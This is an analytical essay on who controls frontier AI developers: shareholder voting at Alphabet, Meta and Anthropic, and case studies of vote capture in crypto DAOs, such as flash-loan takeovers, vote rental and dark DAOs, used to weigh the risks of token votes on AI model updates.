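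Shareholders voted on 23 matters, and the board got its way on all of them. One shareholder proposal asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years. It received 31.1% of the votes, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that 95.9% would have supported it if Class B had been left out. The estimate uses a simple formula:

support without Class B = F ÷ (V − B)

where F is the votes in favour, V is all votes for, against and abstaining, and B is the number of Class B votes. In millions, that is 3,847 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358), or 95.9%.

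The vote totals in the analysis come from Alphabet's SEC filing of 11 June 2026, and the share counts come from the company's April proxy statement. The totals are consistent, since the 12,370 million votes cast and the 580 million for which brokers had no instructions add up to the 12,951 million represented, or 91.3% of all possible votes. The founders' votes made turnout look much higher than it was among outsiders. If all the Class B shares voted, holders of Class A cast only about 69% of their votes on the shareholder proposals.

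Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so the formula makes the large assumption that every Class B share voted with the board, and therefore against this proposal. This produces the highest possible estimate of outside support, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls it conservative. If some Class B holders had voted for the proposal, fewer of the 3,847 million votes in favour would have come from Class A.

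The error is probably too small to change the conclusion. Alphabet's directors and executives hold 92.2% of Class B, and they presumably voted with the board. Even if the owners of the remaining 7.8% had all voted for the proposal, about 80% of Class A votes would still have supported it.

The same analysis estimates that outsiders rejected Alphabet's executive pay programme, with 40.7% in favour compared with 80.75% in the official count. This finding is less secure, because if the remaining Class B holders had all opposed the programme, about 57% of Class A votes would have been in favour.

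Alphabet's founders could also sell many of their shares without losing control. Class B shares convert to Class A when their owners sell them on the market, so each share sold takes ten votes from the insiders and gives the buyer one. Based on the April share counts, Class B would hold a majority of the votes until it fell below about 605 million shares, or 5% of the company. Insiders could sell more than a quarter of their Class B stock before reaching that point.

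### Most outside shareholders voted against AI proposals too

Four of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet were explicitly about AI. The estimates below use the same method, so they are also upper limits on outside support.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | As counted | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
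| Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

All four AI proposals would have failed even if Class B shares had no votes, because most outside shareholders sided with Alphabet's founders. This was not the case for equal voting, which the founders blocked even though nearly all other shareholders wanted it. The AI votes suggest that abolishing dual-class shares may not make developers more cautious.

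The results at Meta were similar. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that a one-share-one-vote proposal there received 26.5%. The founder controlled 60.8% of the votes, leaving 39.2% for everyone else. If all shares had been voted and the founder had opposed the proposal, about 68% of outside votes would have supported it. The true proportion was probably higher, because some outsiders don't vote. But a proposal about the data used to train Meta's AI received only 10.2%, or at least 26% of outside votes by the same calculation.

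Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Founder control can't explain the fall, because Amazon has no ten-vote shares and the founders of Alphabet and Meta already had control in 2024. Shareholders didn't turn against proposals in general either. Randall reports that average support for all shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% to 27.9% in 2026, although the number of environmental and social proposals fell by nearly half.

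Part of the latest fall in average support comes from new, less popular proposals. These included an advisory council on AI for Amazon's workers, which Glass Lewis reports received 0.001%. Support for repeated proposals changed little. The proposal on AI training data received almost the same support in both years at Alphabet (12.4% and 12.3%, by Glass Lewis's count) and at Meta (9.9% and 10.2%). Support for a request that Amazon report on how data centres affect its climate targets fell slightly, from 20.1% to 18.4%. The larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain this way. It may partly reflect a wider decline in institutional support for environmental and social proposals, which Tae and colleagues found was at its lowest in nine years in 2025.

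Glass Lewis interprets the low support for AI governance proposals as reluctance to overrule a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some proposals were poor tests of concern about AI. A shareholder might want strict safety rules and still think that an audit committee, which mainly checks accounts, is the wrong body to enforce them. None of the proposals was about whether Alphabet should release a particular model, so the votes don't show how investors would have voted on that.

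### What shareholders can decide

American company law puts the board in charge of running the business. Shareholders elect the directors and must approve some major changes, such as most mergers. They also vote on executive pay and on proposals from other shareholders, but these votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore a majority. Alphabet holds its pay vote only once every three years, and the next is in 2029.

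Shareholders' real power is electing directors, but they seldom use it to remove anyone. Tae and colleagues found that directors received 91.8% support on average in 2025 and that only 473 of 22,797 failed to win a majority. Shareholder proposals, by contrast, usually fail. In *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues counted 334 that went to a vote in the year to June 2026. Only 13 passed, all on corporate governance.

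A shareholder who wanted a vote on a model update would have trouble getting the question onto the ballot. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the materials they send to voters. But a company can exclude a proposal about its ordinary business, and a decision to release or retrain a particular model would probably count as ordinary business. The AI proposals at Alphabet avoided the problem by asking for reports and better oversight.

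Founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under the current rule, a company can exclude a proposal for some years if it received too little support last time. The threshold starts at 5%. Alphabet's audit committee proposal fell below 5% with all votes counted, but would have cleared it under the estimate that excludes Class B shares.

Even this limited right may soon disappear, because on 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would leave such proposals to state law and each company's own documents. McRitchie (2026), who opposes the change, points out in *Lobby Day* that boards can often amend company bylaws without a shareholder vote. The SEC estimates that abolition would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that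 the SEC put no monetary value on the rule's benefits. The consultation closed on 20 November, and a final decision could come before the 2027 meetings.

The SEC also wants to let management vote a shareholder's shares as it likes on proposals that the company leaves off its voting form, unless the shareholder ticks a box to prevent it. Few retail investors vote at all, so it seems unlikely that many would look for the box.

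SEC staff have already stopped settling most disputes over whether companies may exclude shareholder proposals, which can make it easier for companies to keep them off the ballot. At Amazon, for example, four of the twelve proposals the company tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis. In 2026, it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

Annual meetings are also too infrequent to govern model updates. If a developer updates its models about every seventeen days, it makes around twenty updates between meetings. At Alphabet, only people who owned shares on 6 April could vote on 5 June, and a typical developer would have made three or four updates between those dates.

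Shareholders may still influence a company without winning a vote. In October 2025 Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as the one case where a proposal might have influenced the company. But Alphabet could have created the committee for other reasons, and the committee met only once in 2025.

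### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The banks that managed the sale then bought another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. At that value, the new shareholders bought about 6% of Anthropic.

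They did not get the power to choose any of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws most of its description of the structure from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
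| E | Employees | Mainly a check on the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

On a board of seven, for example, the Trust would elect four directors and the founders would decide the other three through their Class F share. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing more shares can't reduce Class F's 50.1% of the vote. If the other votes were spread among many small holders, Anthropic's HHI would be about 0.25, almost exactly the median for the DAOs on Tally.

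Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, names the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the seven founders behind the Class F share. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of Class F votes would too, and it would pass with 60% overall, so ordinary shareholders would decide the result. This should happen rarely, because when all seven founders vote yes or no, one side must have at least four. A deadlock would require an abstention or a departure.

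Class F shares disappear if the company that holds them has fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then presumably have most of the votes on ordinary business, but the Trust would still elect most of the board because its share has no expiry date.

The Trust has five seats, of which four were filled in October. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Neither public shareholders nor Claude's users elected any of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, though he expects it to run the company once enough founders have left.

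Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, until then, the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees support them. This gives those employees more power than Alphabet's, who receive shares with no votes. But their power matters mainly when the founders and the Trust disagree, and they could not use it to stop a model update that the founders wanted.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh investors' financial interests against the interests of people its business affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In principle, this duty protects outsiders more than a normal company's duties would. However, under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so a patient harmed by a model could not use it to challenge the board.

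### OpenAI and SpaceX

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft held about 27% but could not choose the board. Employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation has a duty to its charitable mission, but the public doesn't elect the people who run it.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Before its merger with xAI, he owned about 42% of the equity and controlled about 79% of the votes, according to filings with the US communications regulator, so he could outvote all the other owners combined. The merger and the June listing will have changed the exact proportions.

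OpenAI's arrangement is more like Anthropic's Trust than Musk's control, because the foundation's directors can't simply keep the company's profits for themselves. The foundation and the Trust protect outsiders only as well as the people running them choose to. If those people did the job badly, the public couldn't vote them out.

### Should founders keep control?

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects a company from investors who want quick profits. This could matter a great deal for an AI developer, because holding back a model costs money immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may fall mostly on people outside the company. If ordinary shareholders could replace the board, they might remove directors who delayed a profitable release. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders can't replace the board, and no buyer can take control by purchasing Class A shares.

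The voting record gives this argument some support. Alphabet's outside shareholders would have rejected all four AI proposals on their own, even though three asked only for a report. The same shareholders seem unlikely to vote to delay a model that was about to make them money.

Some financial evidence also supports giving founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who studied technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of shares returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. Founders may make better decisions when investors can't remove them. But founders of the most promising companies are also best placed to demand extra votes, which could explain some or all of the difference. High returns also don't show that a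 company treated the public well.

The main argument against founder control is that nobody can correct founders who turn out to be wrong or self-interested. Founders may also lose less than other owners from a bad decision. Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, a combined stake of about 9% of the company at the press valuation. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share.

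Suppose a decision reduced the company's value by 1%, or $15 billion. The founders would lose about $1.4 billion with their present stake, but only about $280 million after giving away 80% of it. In the model by Han, Lee and Li, a large holder makes a harmful change when its private benefit exceeds its own losses plus the cost of buying votes. Anthropic's founders would not need to buy votes, and their losses would shrink as they gave shares away. Their promise to give shares away suggests that they care about more than money, and the model ignores such motives. But the governance structure would stay the same if their motives changed.

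A company whose founders control the votes still faces commercial pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It must earn or borrow most of the difference, so customers and lenders can influence its decisions without owning shares. By his reading, the prospectus also ties the company's success against its rivals to using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Founders who can ignore a shareholder's demand for a faster release will find it much harder to ignore a competitor's release.

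## How have concentrated interests captured votes?

Founders who keep a majority of the shares don't need to gather votes, but outsiders attacking DAOs, where votes trade freely, have had to gather them for each attack. Some did so for less than the price of a laptop. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 attacks and mishaps involving DAOs. Half involved someone who held or acquired enough tokens to sway a vote, four involved payments for votes, nine relied on misleading or distracting voters, and nine relied on faulty software. Some incidents fall into more than one category. Exploiting a software fault alone is theft rather than capture, so the cases below are those that depended mainly on votes.

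### Buying votes that few people use

The lending platform Term Finance ran vaults that pooled customers' money and lent it out. Each vault had its own DAO, but depositors could vote only after exchanging their vault shares for voting tokens, which almost none had done. *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, an incident report by Nexus Mutual, a company that covers losses from such takeovers, found that five ballots between August 2025 and June 2026 had received no votes.

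On 17 August 2026 an attacker deposited 0.5 ether, the currency of Ethereum, in the largest vault. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* values the deposit at about $951. Only registered shares could vote, and according to the security firm BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), the attacker held 0.485 of the vault's 0.535 registered shares, or 90.66%. Sawinyh's *Term Finance* (2026) concludes that the attacker never had a majority, but its figure of 0.017% is the attacker's portion of all the vault's shares, including those that could not vote. On 21 August a second wallet put $5 into each of five other vaults and owned every registered vote in them.

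The attacker then proposed to move the vaults' money out. Term's genuine ballots asked depositors to vote yes if they wanted to veto a change. The attacker copied this wording for the largest vault, so anyone who followed the instruction would have voted for the theft. The proposal was public for six days, but only the attacker voted. It took effect on 23 August. Its first step cancelled Term's seven-day timelock, and the attacker took $8.47 million.

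The largest depositor could have stopped the theft, but registered its 2,837 shares about an hour and a half after it happened. Those shares were almost the vault's entire supply and nearly 6,000 times the attacker's holding. Late registrations did save two smaller vaults. Term Labs, the developer, then closed the affected vaults and wrote down shares in the largest one by 97.1%. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) relays the company's statement that it had restored the vaults' fixed-rate loans by 25 August. The stolen money was still in the attacker's wallet when Nexus Mutual wrote its report. The loss came to about 68% of everything in Term's vaults, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

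A month later an attacker took over Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into long-term maintenance earlier in the year. The proposal, titled "AI Agent Takeover", looked like an experiment in letting AI help run the network. *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attacker bought 31.6 million tokens for $20,199 about eleven minutes before voting closed. Neutron evidently counted tokens bought during the vote, so the late purchase left opponents almost no time to respond. The tokens that holders had locked up to vote were worth about $113,000, and those tokens controlled assets worth about $9.4 million.

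The attacker got away with only about $1.8 million because network operators intervened, not because of any safeguard in the vote. Toon (2026) reported in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that Neutron's operators paused the network, trapping an estimated $5 million. The operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, also halted theirs for more than 24 hours, according to the same report. White explains in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that Cosmos Hub's operators used the halt to move coins from the attacker's wallet into one that a group of them controlled jointly.

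BonkDAO, which manages funds for a joke cryptocurrency called Bonk, lost about $20 million to a purchase of cheap votes in July 2026. In October, an attacker gained control of the DAO of Hifi Finance, a lending platform, through a last-minute vote. Four transfers funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, paid for the vote. The attacker then created 25 million new governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral left the platform. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* takes this account from a single blockchain researcher, Spreek, and doesn't include the cost of the votes or the amount users recovered.

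Hifi had looked vulnerable for years. In data from March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that holders cast only 2% of its tokens in an average vote. Three addresses each held more tokens than all of Hifi's delegates combined, so any of them could have taken over by delegating to itself.

In June 2026 an attacker bought more than half of the 16,384 tokens of a small project called Token of Power. BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* describes how the attacker used this majority to create 10 billion more tokens, then sold them for about $1.6 million. Creating new tokens can make a temporary majority permanent, and after an increase this large the original holders could never win another vote.

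Most of these projects were small or neglected. A frontier developer's first ballot would attract far more attention, but its hundredth might not. In 2023 an attacker tested the DAO of Synthetify, a trading platform, by posting more than 20 pointless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker hid a theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed. Frequent ballots on minor updates could lead a developer's voters to stop reading the proposals.

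### Borrowing a majority

An attacker doesn't have to keep the tokens, or even own them. A flash loan lets someone borrow and repay money within a single blockchain transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because the whole transaction fails if the borrower can't repay.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker used flash loans of about $1 billion to take over Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency intended to stay at one dollar. Beanstalk let depositors vote as soon as they deposited, and a two-thirds majority could approve an emergency change immediately. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, won the vote, emptied the project's funds and repaid the loans in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept around $76 million.

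The proposal, described as a donation to Ukraine, had been public for about a day, but once the attack began, it was over before anyone could vote against it. The attacker kept the money. Beanstalk's team closed the project and reopened it that August, replacing the token vote with a small group of known signatories.

Longer loans are easier to spot. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that in early 2022 Justin Sun, who founded the blockchain Tron, apparently borrowed many MakerDAO tokens to influence a vote. Sun returned them without voting after other members noticed. Most DAOs now prevent flash-loan attacks by recording holdings before voting starts, but this doesn't prevent attacks that use week-long loans.

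### Exchanges that vote with customers' coins

Sun had already won a vote in 2020 with coins that belonged to other people. Steem is a blockchain for blogging, and its coin holders elect 20 main operators, called witnesses, who decide what software it runs. That February, Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the main Steem website. The deal included roughly a fifth of all Steem coins, which Steemit had promised not to vote with. The witnesses doubted that Sun would keep that promise, so they changed the software to freeze those coins.

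On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted with coins they held for their customers. Their votes and Sun's own replaced all 20 witnesses with operators who supported Sun. The exchanges spent nothing to vote, and their customers bore the risk because voting locked up the coins, which normally took 13 weeks to release in full.

Steem's users noticed within hours because the votes were public. Binance's chief executive said the exchange had believed it was supporting a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes, and the old witnesses regained some seats but not control. On 20 March much of the community left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded Steemit's coins.

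Leaving worked because anyone can copy an open blockchain, but users of a closed AI model can't take a copy with them if they lose a vote. A developer would also have to decide whether a business that resells its model can vote on behalf of its customers, who may not know about the vote.

### Was Compound's Proposal 289 an attack?

In July 2024 a group of large token holders calling itself the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, asked the lending platform Compound for 499,000 of its tokens, then worth about $24 million. The tokens would go into an investment product the group had designed. Compound's members had already rejected two similar proposals.

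The third Compound proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), by the team that measured concentration in 48 DAOs, linked the campaign to 29 addresses. Over four months, these addresses had received more than 560,000 tokens through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. Members suspected that the group had only about 325,000. The proposal's supporters cast 82% of their votes in the last 34 minutes, which left opponents little time to respond.

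Compound's security adviser and several of its delegates called this an attack. Pahari and colleagues agree, citing the late surge of votes and the drop in opposition from one proposal to the next. Opposition probably fell because members expected the third proposal to fail like the first two.

Humpy denied that it was theft. Supporters could point out that the group had paid market prices for its tokens, published its proposal and won a majority under rules that everyone had accepted. Compound let people buy votes and cast them at the last minute. Opponents had the same voting period and more than 600,000 votes, and they lost partly because they didn't turn out more. If the result is invalid because the winners were rich and organised, it is hard to see which token votes would be valid.

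The vote was valid under Compound's rules, but it was also an attempt at capture, because the group that gathered the votes would have benefited most while the other holders would have given up control of $24 million. Within days, Humpy cancelled the proposal in return for work on a plan to pay all token holders a share of Compound's income. Compound later gave a guardian the power to veto proposals.

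Pahari and colleagues found seven DAOs, including Uniswap, that still had the same three weaknesses as Compound: anyone could buy votes, anyone could cast them at the last minute, and nobody could stop a harmful proposal after it passed.

### Renting votes

Many token holders never vote, so they lose nothing obvious by renting out their votes. Paladin Lending, for example, collects tokens from holders and rents out the votes attached to them. The renter never receives the tokens, so they don't have to put down a deposit. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin had too few tokens on offer for anyone to capture a DAO with rented votes alone.

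Token holders delegate their tokens to LobbyFi, a service that sells the right to decide how it votes and shares the income with them. In April 2025, one buyer paid 5 ether, just under $10,000, to direct votes from about 19 million Arbitrum tokens in an election to an oversight committee. The tokens were worth around $6.5 million, so renting their votes cost about 0.15% of the price of buying them. The purchase gave the buyer more votes than any of Arbitrum's largest delegates had, and no rule forbade it at the time. Members noticed because LobbyFi publishes its sales, and they argued about whether to discount bought votes or ban the practice.

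Supporters and opponents of a proposal are rarely equally able to bid for votes, though LobbyFi's defenders argue that an open market is better than a secret one and that anyone who dislikes a proposal can bid against it. Suppose a proposal would bring one company $50,000 and cost 10,000 holders $10 each, or $100,000 in total. The company would still profit after paying $10,000 for the votes. To outbid it, the holders would have to find each other and collect more than a dollar from everyone, and each would be better off if the others paid.

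The same problem makes small holders cheap to bribe. A holder with 250 tokens worth $5 each would lose $250 if a bad proposal cut their value by 20%. But that holder's vote will almost certainly not change the result, so selling it for even $5 seems worthwhile. If enough holders sell their votes at that price, the proposal passes and each of them is $245 worse off.

Delegates can be cheap to bribe too, because they may control far more votes than their own tokens give them. A delegate with a million votes but only 1,000 tokens of their own would lose $1,000 in the same example. Feichtinger and colleagues expect reputation to restrain most delegates, since voters usually know who their delegates are and a delegate who took a bribe could lose future income or face criminal charges.

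### Lowering the quorum at Abracadabra

People who run a DAO can make a vote easier to win by changing the rules for what counts as a valid result. Abracadabra issued Magic Internet Money, a digital currency meant to be worth a dollar. In September 2026, Abracadabra's managers proposed closing the project and paying holders of the currency four cents on the dollar. The proposal failed because it drew just over 100 million votes, far below the quorum of 3 billion.

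The managers tried again in October with a quorum of 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000. Harrison (2026) found in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that only two addresses voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes. Nearly all of them came from tokens bought mostly with money from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. That wallet cast the other 296 million votes, without which the proposal would have missed even the new quorum. The voting website still listed the proposal as rejected because it applied the old quorum.

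The managers had a reason to change the rule. By their account, only about 1 billion tokens were left, so no vote could have reached the old quorum of 3 billion, and the people with access to the website's settings had stopped responding. A quorum of 30% is also higher than many DAOs require. But a quorum is meant to show that enough independent people took part, and treasury tokens are not evidence of that. The managers also announced the new quorum in the same proposal that depended on it.

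Critics noticed immediately, and one developer called the September attempt "treasury looting". White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that wallets controlled by the project had moved about $8.3 million in July without explanation, after an earlier low-turnout vote put new managers in charge. The closure plan counted only $900,000 towards repaying holders. Nobody has proved that the managers kept the money. Holders of Magic Internet Money had the most to lose, but they could vote only if they also held the governance token. By late October, nobody had reversed the result.

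### The price of capture

An attacker's net cost is what the votes cost, minus what the tokens are still worth afterwards:

net cost = n × p + f − r

Here n is the number of votes needed, p is their average price, f covers fees and interest, and r is the resale value. Ignoring the risk of punishment, an attack is profitable if the gain exceeds the net cost.

At Term, n was tiny because few depositors had registered. Each share of the largest vault was worth 1.0308 ether before the theft and 0.0298 ether afterwards, so the resale value of the attacker's 0.485 shares was about 0.014 ether after the theft.

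| Term Finance, August 2026 | Largest vault | Five other vaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for votes | $951 | $25 | $976 |
| Resale value afterwards | $27 | $0 (assumed) | $27 |
| Net cost before fees | $924 | $25 | $949 |
| Gain | $6.79 million | $1.68 million | $8.47 million |

The attacker gained about $8,900 for every dollar spent on votes. The $951 figure for that spending may be too low, because it implies an ether price about a fifth below the price on the day of the theft. But the two wallets started with 1 ether each, so even at the higher price the attacker can't have spent more than about $4,800, including all fees. At that limit, the gain would still be nearly $1,800 per dollar.

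Higher turnout would have made the attack much harder to finance. If every share in the largest vault had been registered and voted against the proposal, the attacker would have needed to deposit about 2,926 ether, or $7 million, just to match them. But a successful attacker would have recovered that deposit and taken everyone else's, so higher turnout would have raised the upfront money needed far more than the net cost.

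Resale value mattered more at Compound. The group obtained about 560,000 tokens through exchanges. At about $48 each, they were worth $27 million, more than the $24 million it was asking for. But the group could sell the tokens afterwards, and even if the price had fallen by 20%, it would have lost only about $5.4 million.

Feichtinger and colleagues tried to identify vulnerable DAOs by comparing the value of each one's assets with the value of its delegated votes. In March 2024, the assets of Ampleforth, a digital currency project, excluding its own token, were worth five times as much as its delegated votes. This measure would have missed Hifi, which had almost no treasury, because the attacker took customers' collateral instead.

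They also checked how many tokens a buyer could get on Uniswap, the largest exchange that runs on Ethereum itself. A buyer could get enough to match the votes cast on an average proposal in only two of the 26 DAOs, and less than 15% of the number needed at Compound. But the group behind Proposal 289 used ordinary exchanges and loans, and the researchers had warned that their figures excluded ordinary exchanges.

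### Why a model could be worth more than its votes

An attacker can usually steal no more from a DAO than the DAO controls. A decision about a frontier model could be worth much more than that to an outsider, such as a competitor that wants a release delayed or a cybercriminal who wants a safeguard removed.

In the invented DAO described earlier, enough tokens to win would cost $1.25 million. If the attacker sold them later at a 20% loss, the net cost would be $250,000. If the attacker were a rival with $10 billion in yearly sales, and delaying a new model raised those sales by 1%, the rival would gain $100 million in revenue, or 400 times the net cost. Even if only a tenth of that revenue were profit, the profit would be 40 times the net cost.

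The price of votes depends on how a developer designs them. Someone who bought 1% of Anthropic for about $15 billion couldn't outvote the founders. A token that carried votes but no share of the profits would be far cheaper, because investors would have little reason to want it. Developers might prefer such a token because it wouldn't dilute their shareholders.

Giving each user one vote would not solve the problem, since people can sell those votes too, and a buyer has to spend less when the vote is closer. If 1 million users voted and were evenly divided, an extra 50,000 votes would decide the outcome. At $10 each, they would cost $500,000.

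A captured vote on a model might also be harder to reverse. The attacker at Neutron kept only about a fifth of the money because operators could freeze the rest. If a vote led a developer to publish a model's weights, thousands of people could copy them within a day, and no later vote would get them back. Restoring a weakened safeguard wouldn't undo the harm done in the meantime, and if no money is missing, people may not notice that anything is wrong.

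### Vote buying in secret

LobbyFi's vote sales caused an argument because people could see them. In 2018, the computer scientist Philip Daian and colleagues described a way to buy votes in secret, which they called a dark DAO.

In ordinary vote buying, the seller may take the money and vote the other way, or the buyer may refuse to pay. Public blockchains partly solve this problem because the buyer can check how each address voted. A dark DAO goes further by using a sealed program whose contents even the person running the machine can't read. The seller gives the program control of a voting key but keeps the tokens. The program then votes as the buyer instructed and pays the seller automatically.

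To an observer, a sold vote looks like any other, because the tokens stay at the seller's address and the buyer can pay separately. The vote-buying program can also hide how many people have sold their votes, even from the sellers. Investigators might notice thousands of inactive holders suddenly voting the same way, but an honest campaign could produce the same pattern.

Secret ballots would help against simple bribery, because a seller couldn't prove how they had voted. They are much less useful when a program controls the seller's voting key, because the buyer then doesn't need proof. Banning the sale of tokens wouldn't be enough either, because the seller keeps the tokens.

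James Austgen and colleagues studied dark DAOs further in 2023 and later published working prototypes. In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use, but a successful one would leave no obvious evidence.

A vote-buying scheme would still need sellers. To recruit thousands of them, a buyer would have to advertise, and someone might tell the people running the vote. Secrecy is probably easiest when a few large delegates hold most of the votes, because the buyer has fewer people to approach. In that case the buyer may not need any special technology.

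### The captures that nobody reports

The known cases are not a fair sample. Feichtinger and colleagues found theirs by searching papers, audits, news, blogs and social media, and by asking experts. Such a search is certain to turn up a theft of $8 million but may miss an attempt that failed quietly. If a company gently steered every vote in its favour, nobody would report it as an incident.

Some failures do become public. Pahari and colleagues identified ten attacks in the same collection that relied on acquiring tokens, and five of them failed. Nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed, so this doesn't mean that half of all attempts fail. In August 2026 Binance announced that it had spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury, with less than 48 hours to spare (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal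 Threat*). Binance had an obvious interest in publicising its success, but other defenders may prefer not to reveal how close they came to losing.

Reports also tend to appear before the outcome is clear. The Block mentions an attacker who spent about $1,800 on tokens in March 2026 to threaten $1.08 million at Moonwell, a lending platform. In September, Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) warned that someone had gathered about 504,000 tokens, enough to reach YAM's quorum and put $337,000 at risk. Neither report gives the outcome.

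Luck can decide whether an attempted theft succeeds. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, an almost abandoned investment project, and tried to take its remaining funds. One of the founders appealed for votes, and members narrowly defeated the proposal. Six days later a second attacker bought more tokens and had enough to win. The members' only defence was a proposal they had made earlier, which would have locked the funds away permanently. The incident counts as a failed attack, although the attacker received about $10,000 to withdraw.

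Quiet influence is harder to classify. Aave is one of the largest lending platforms run by a DAO, and a company called Aave Labs develops much of its software. Protos' *Inside DeFi 007* describes a vote on the company's $51 million budget request, which passed with 52.6% in favour. Holders voted with just under 1.2 million tokens, less than 8% of those in circulation, so the margin was roughly 60,000 tokens if nobody abstained. Marc Zeller, a prominent delegate, claimed that three large addresses linked to the company had swung the result. Zeller's organisation announced the next day that it was leaving.

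Aave Labs may have deserved the money, and large holders are entitled to vote for a supplier they trust. The vote was capture only if the budget served the company at the other holders' expense, and voting records alone can't show whether it did. Nobody stole anything or broke a rule, so a list of attacks would be unlikely to include the vote. A developer's major shareholders or business partners could influence votes on model updates in the same way for years.

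## Does delegated voting spread power or gather it?

Delegation can reduce a large holder's share of the vote by bringing in votes that nobody would otherwise cast. But those votes usually go to a few delegates, who then become worth capturing. Whether delegation spreads power or gathers it depends mostly on how many delegates share the votes and who backs them.

### From one step to liquid democracy

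Liquid democracy is a form of delegation in which delegates can pass the votes they receive to someone else. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes. Ana can take her vote back at any time, or vote directly on a question she cares about. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) describe it in *Liquid Democracy* as a compromise between direct and representative democracy. DAO members often call their own systems liquid democracy, although delegates in Uniswap and Compound can't pass on the votes they receive.

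In the example electorate used earlier, the largest holder has 300,000 of 1 million tokens, ten others have 30,000 each, and 40,000 small holders have 10 each. Only 2,000 of the small holders vote. Suppose 19,000 of the small holders who don't vote delegate their 190,000 tokens, either to one person or equally to 19 people.

| Votes cast | No delegation | One delegate | 19 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
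| Total | 620,000 | 810,000 | 810,000 |
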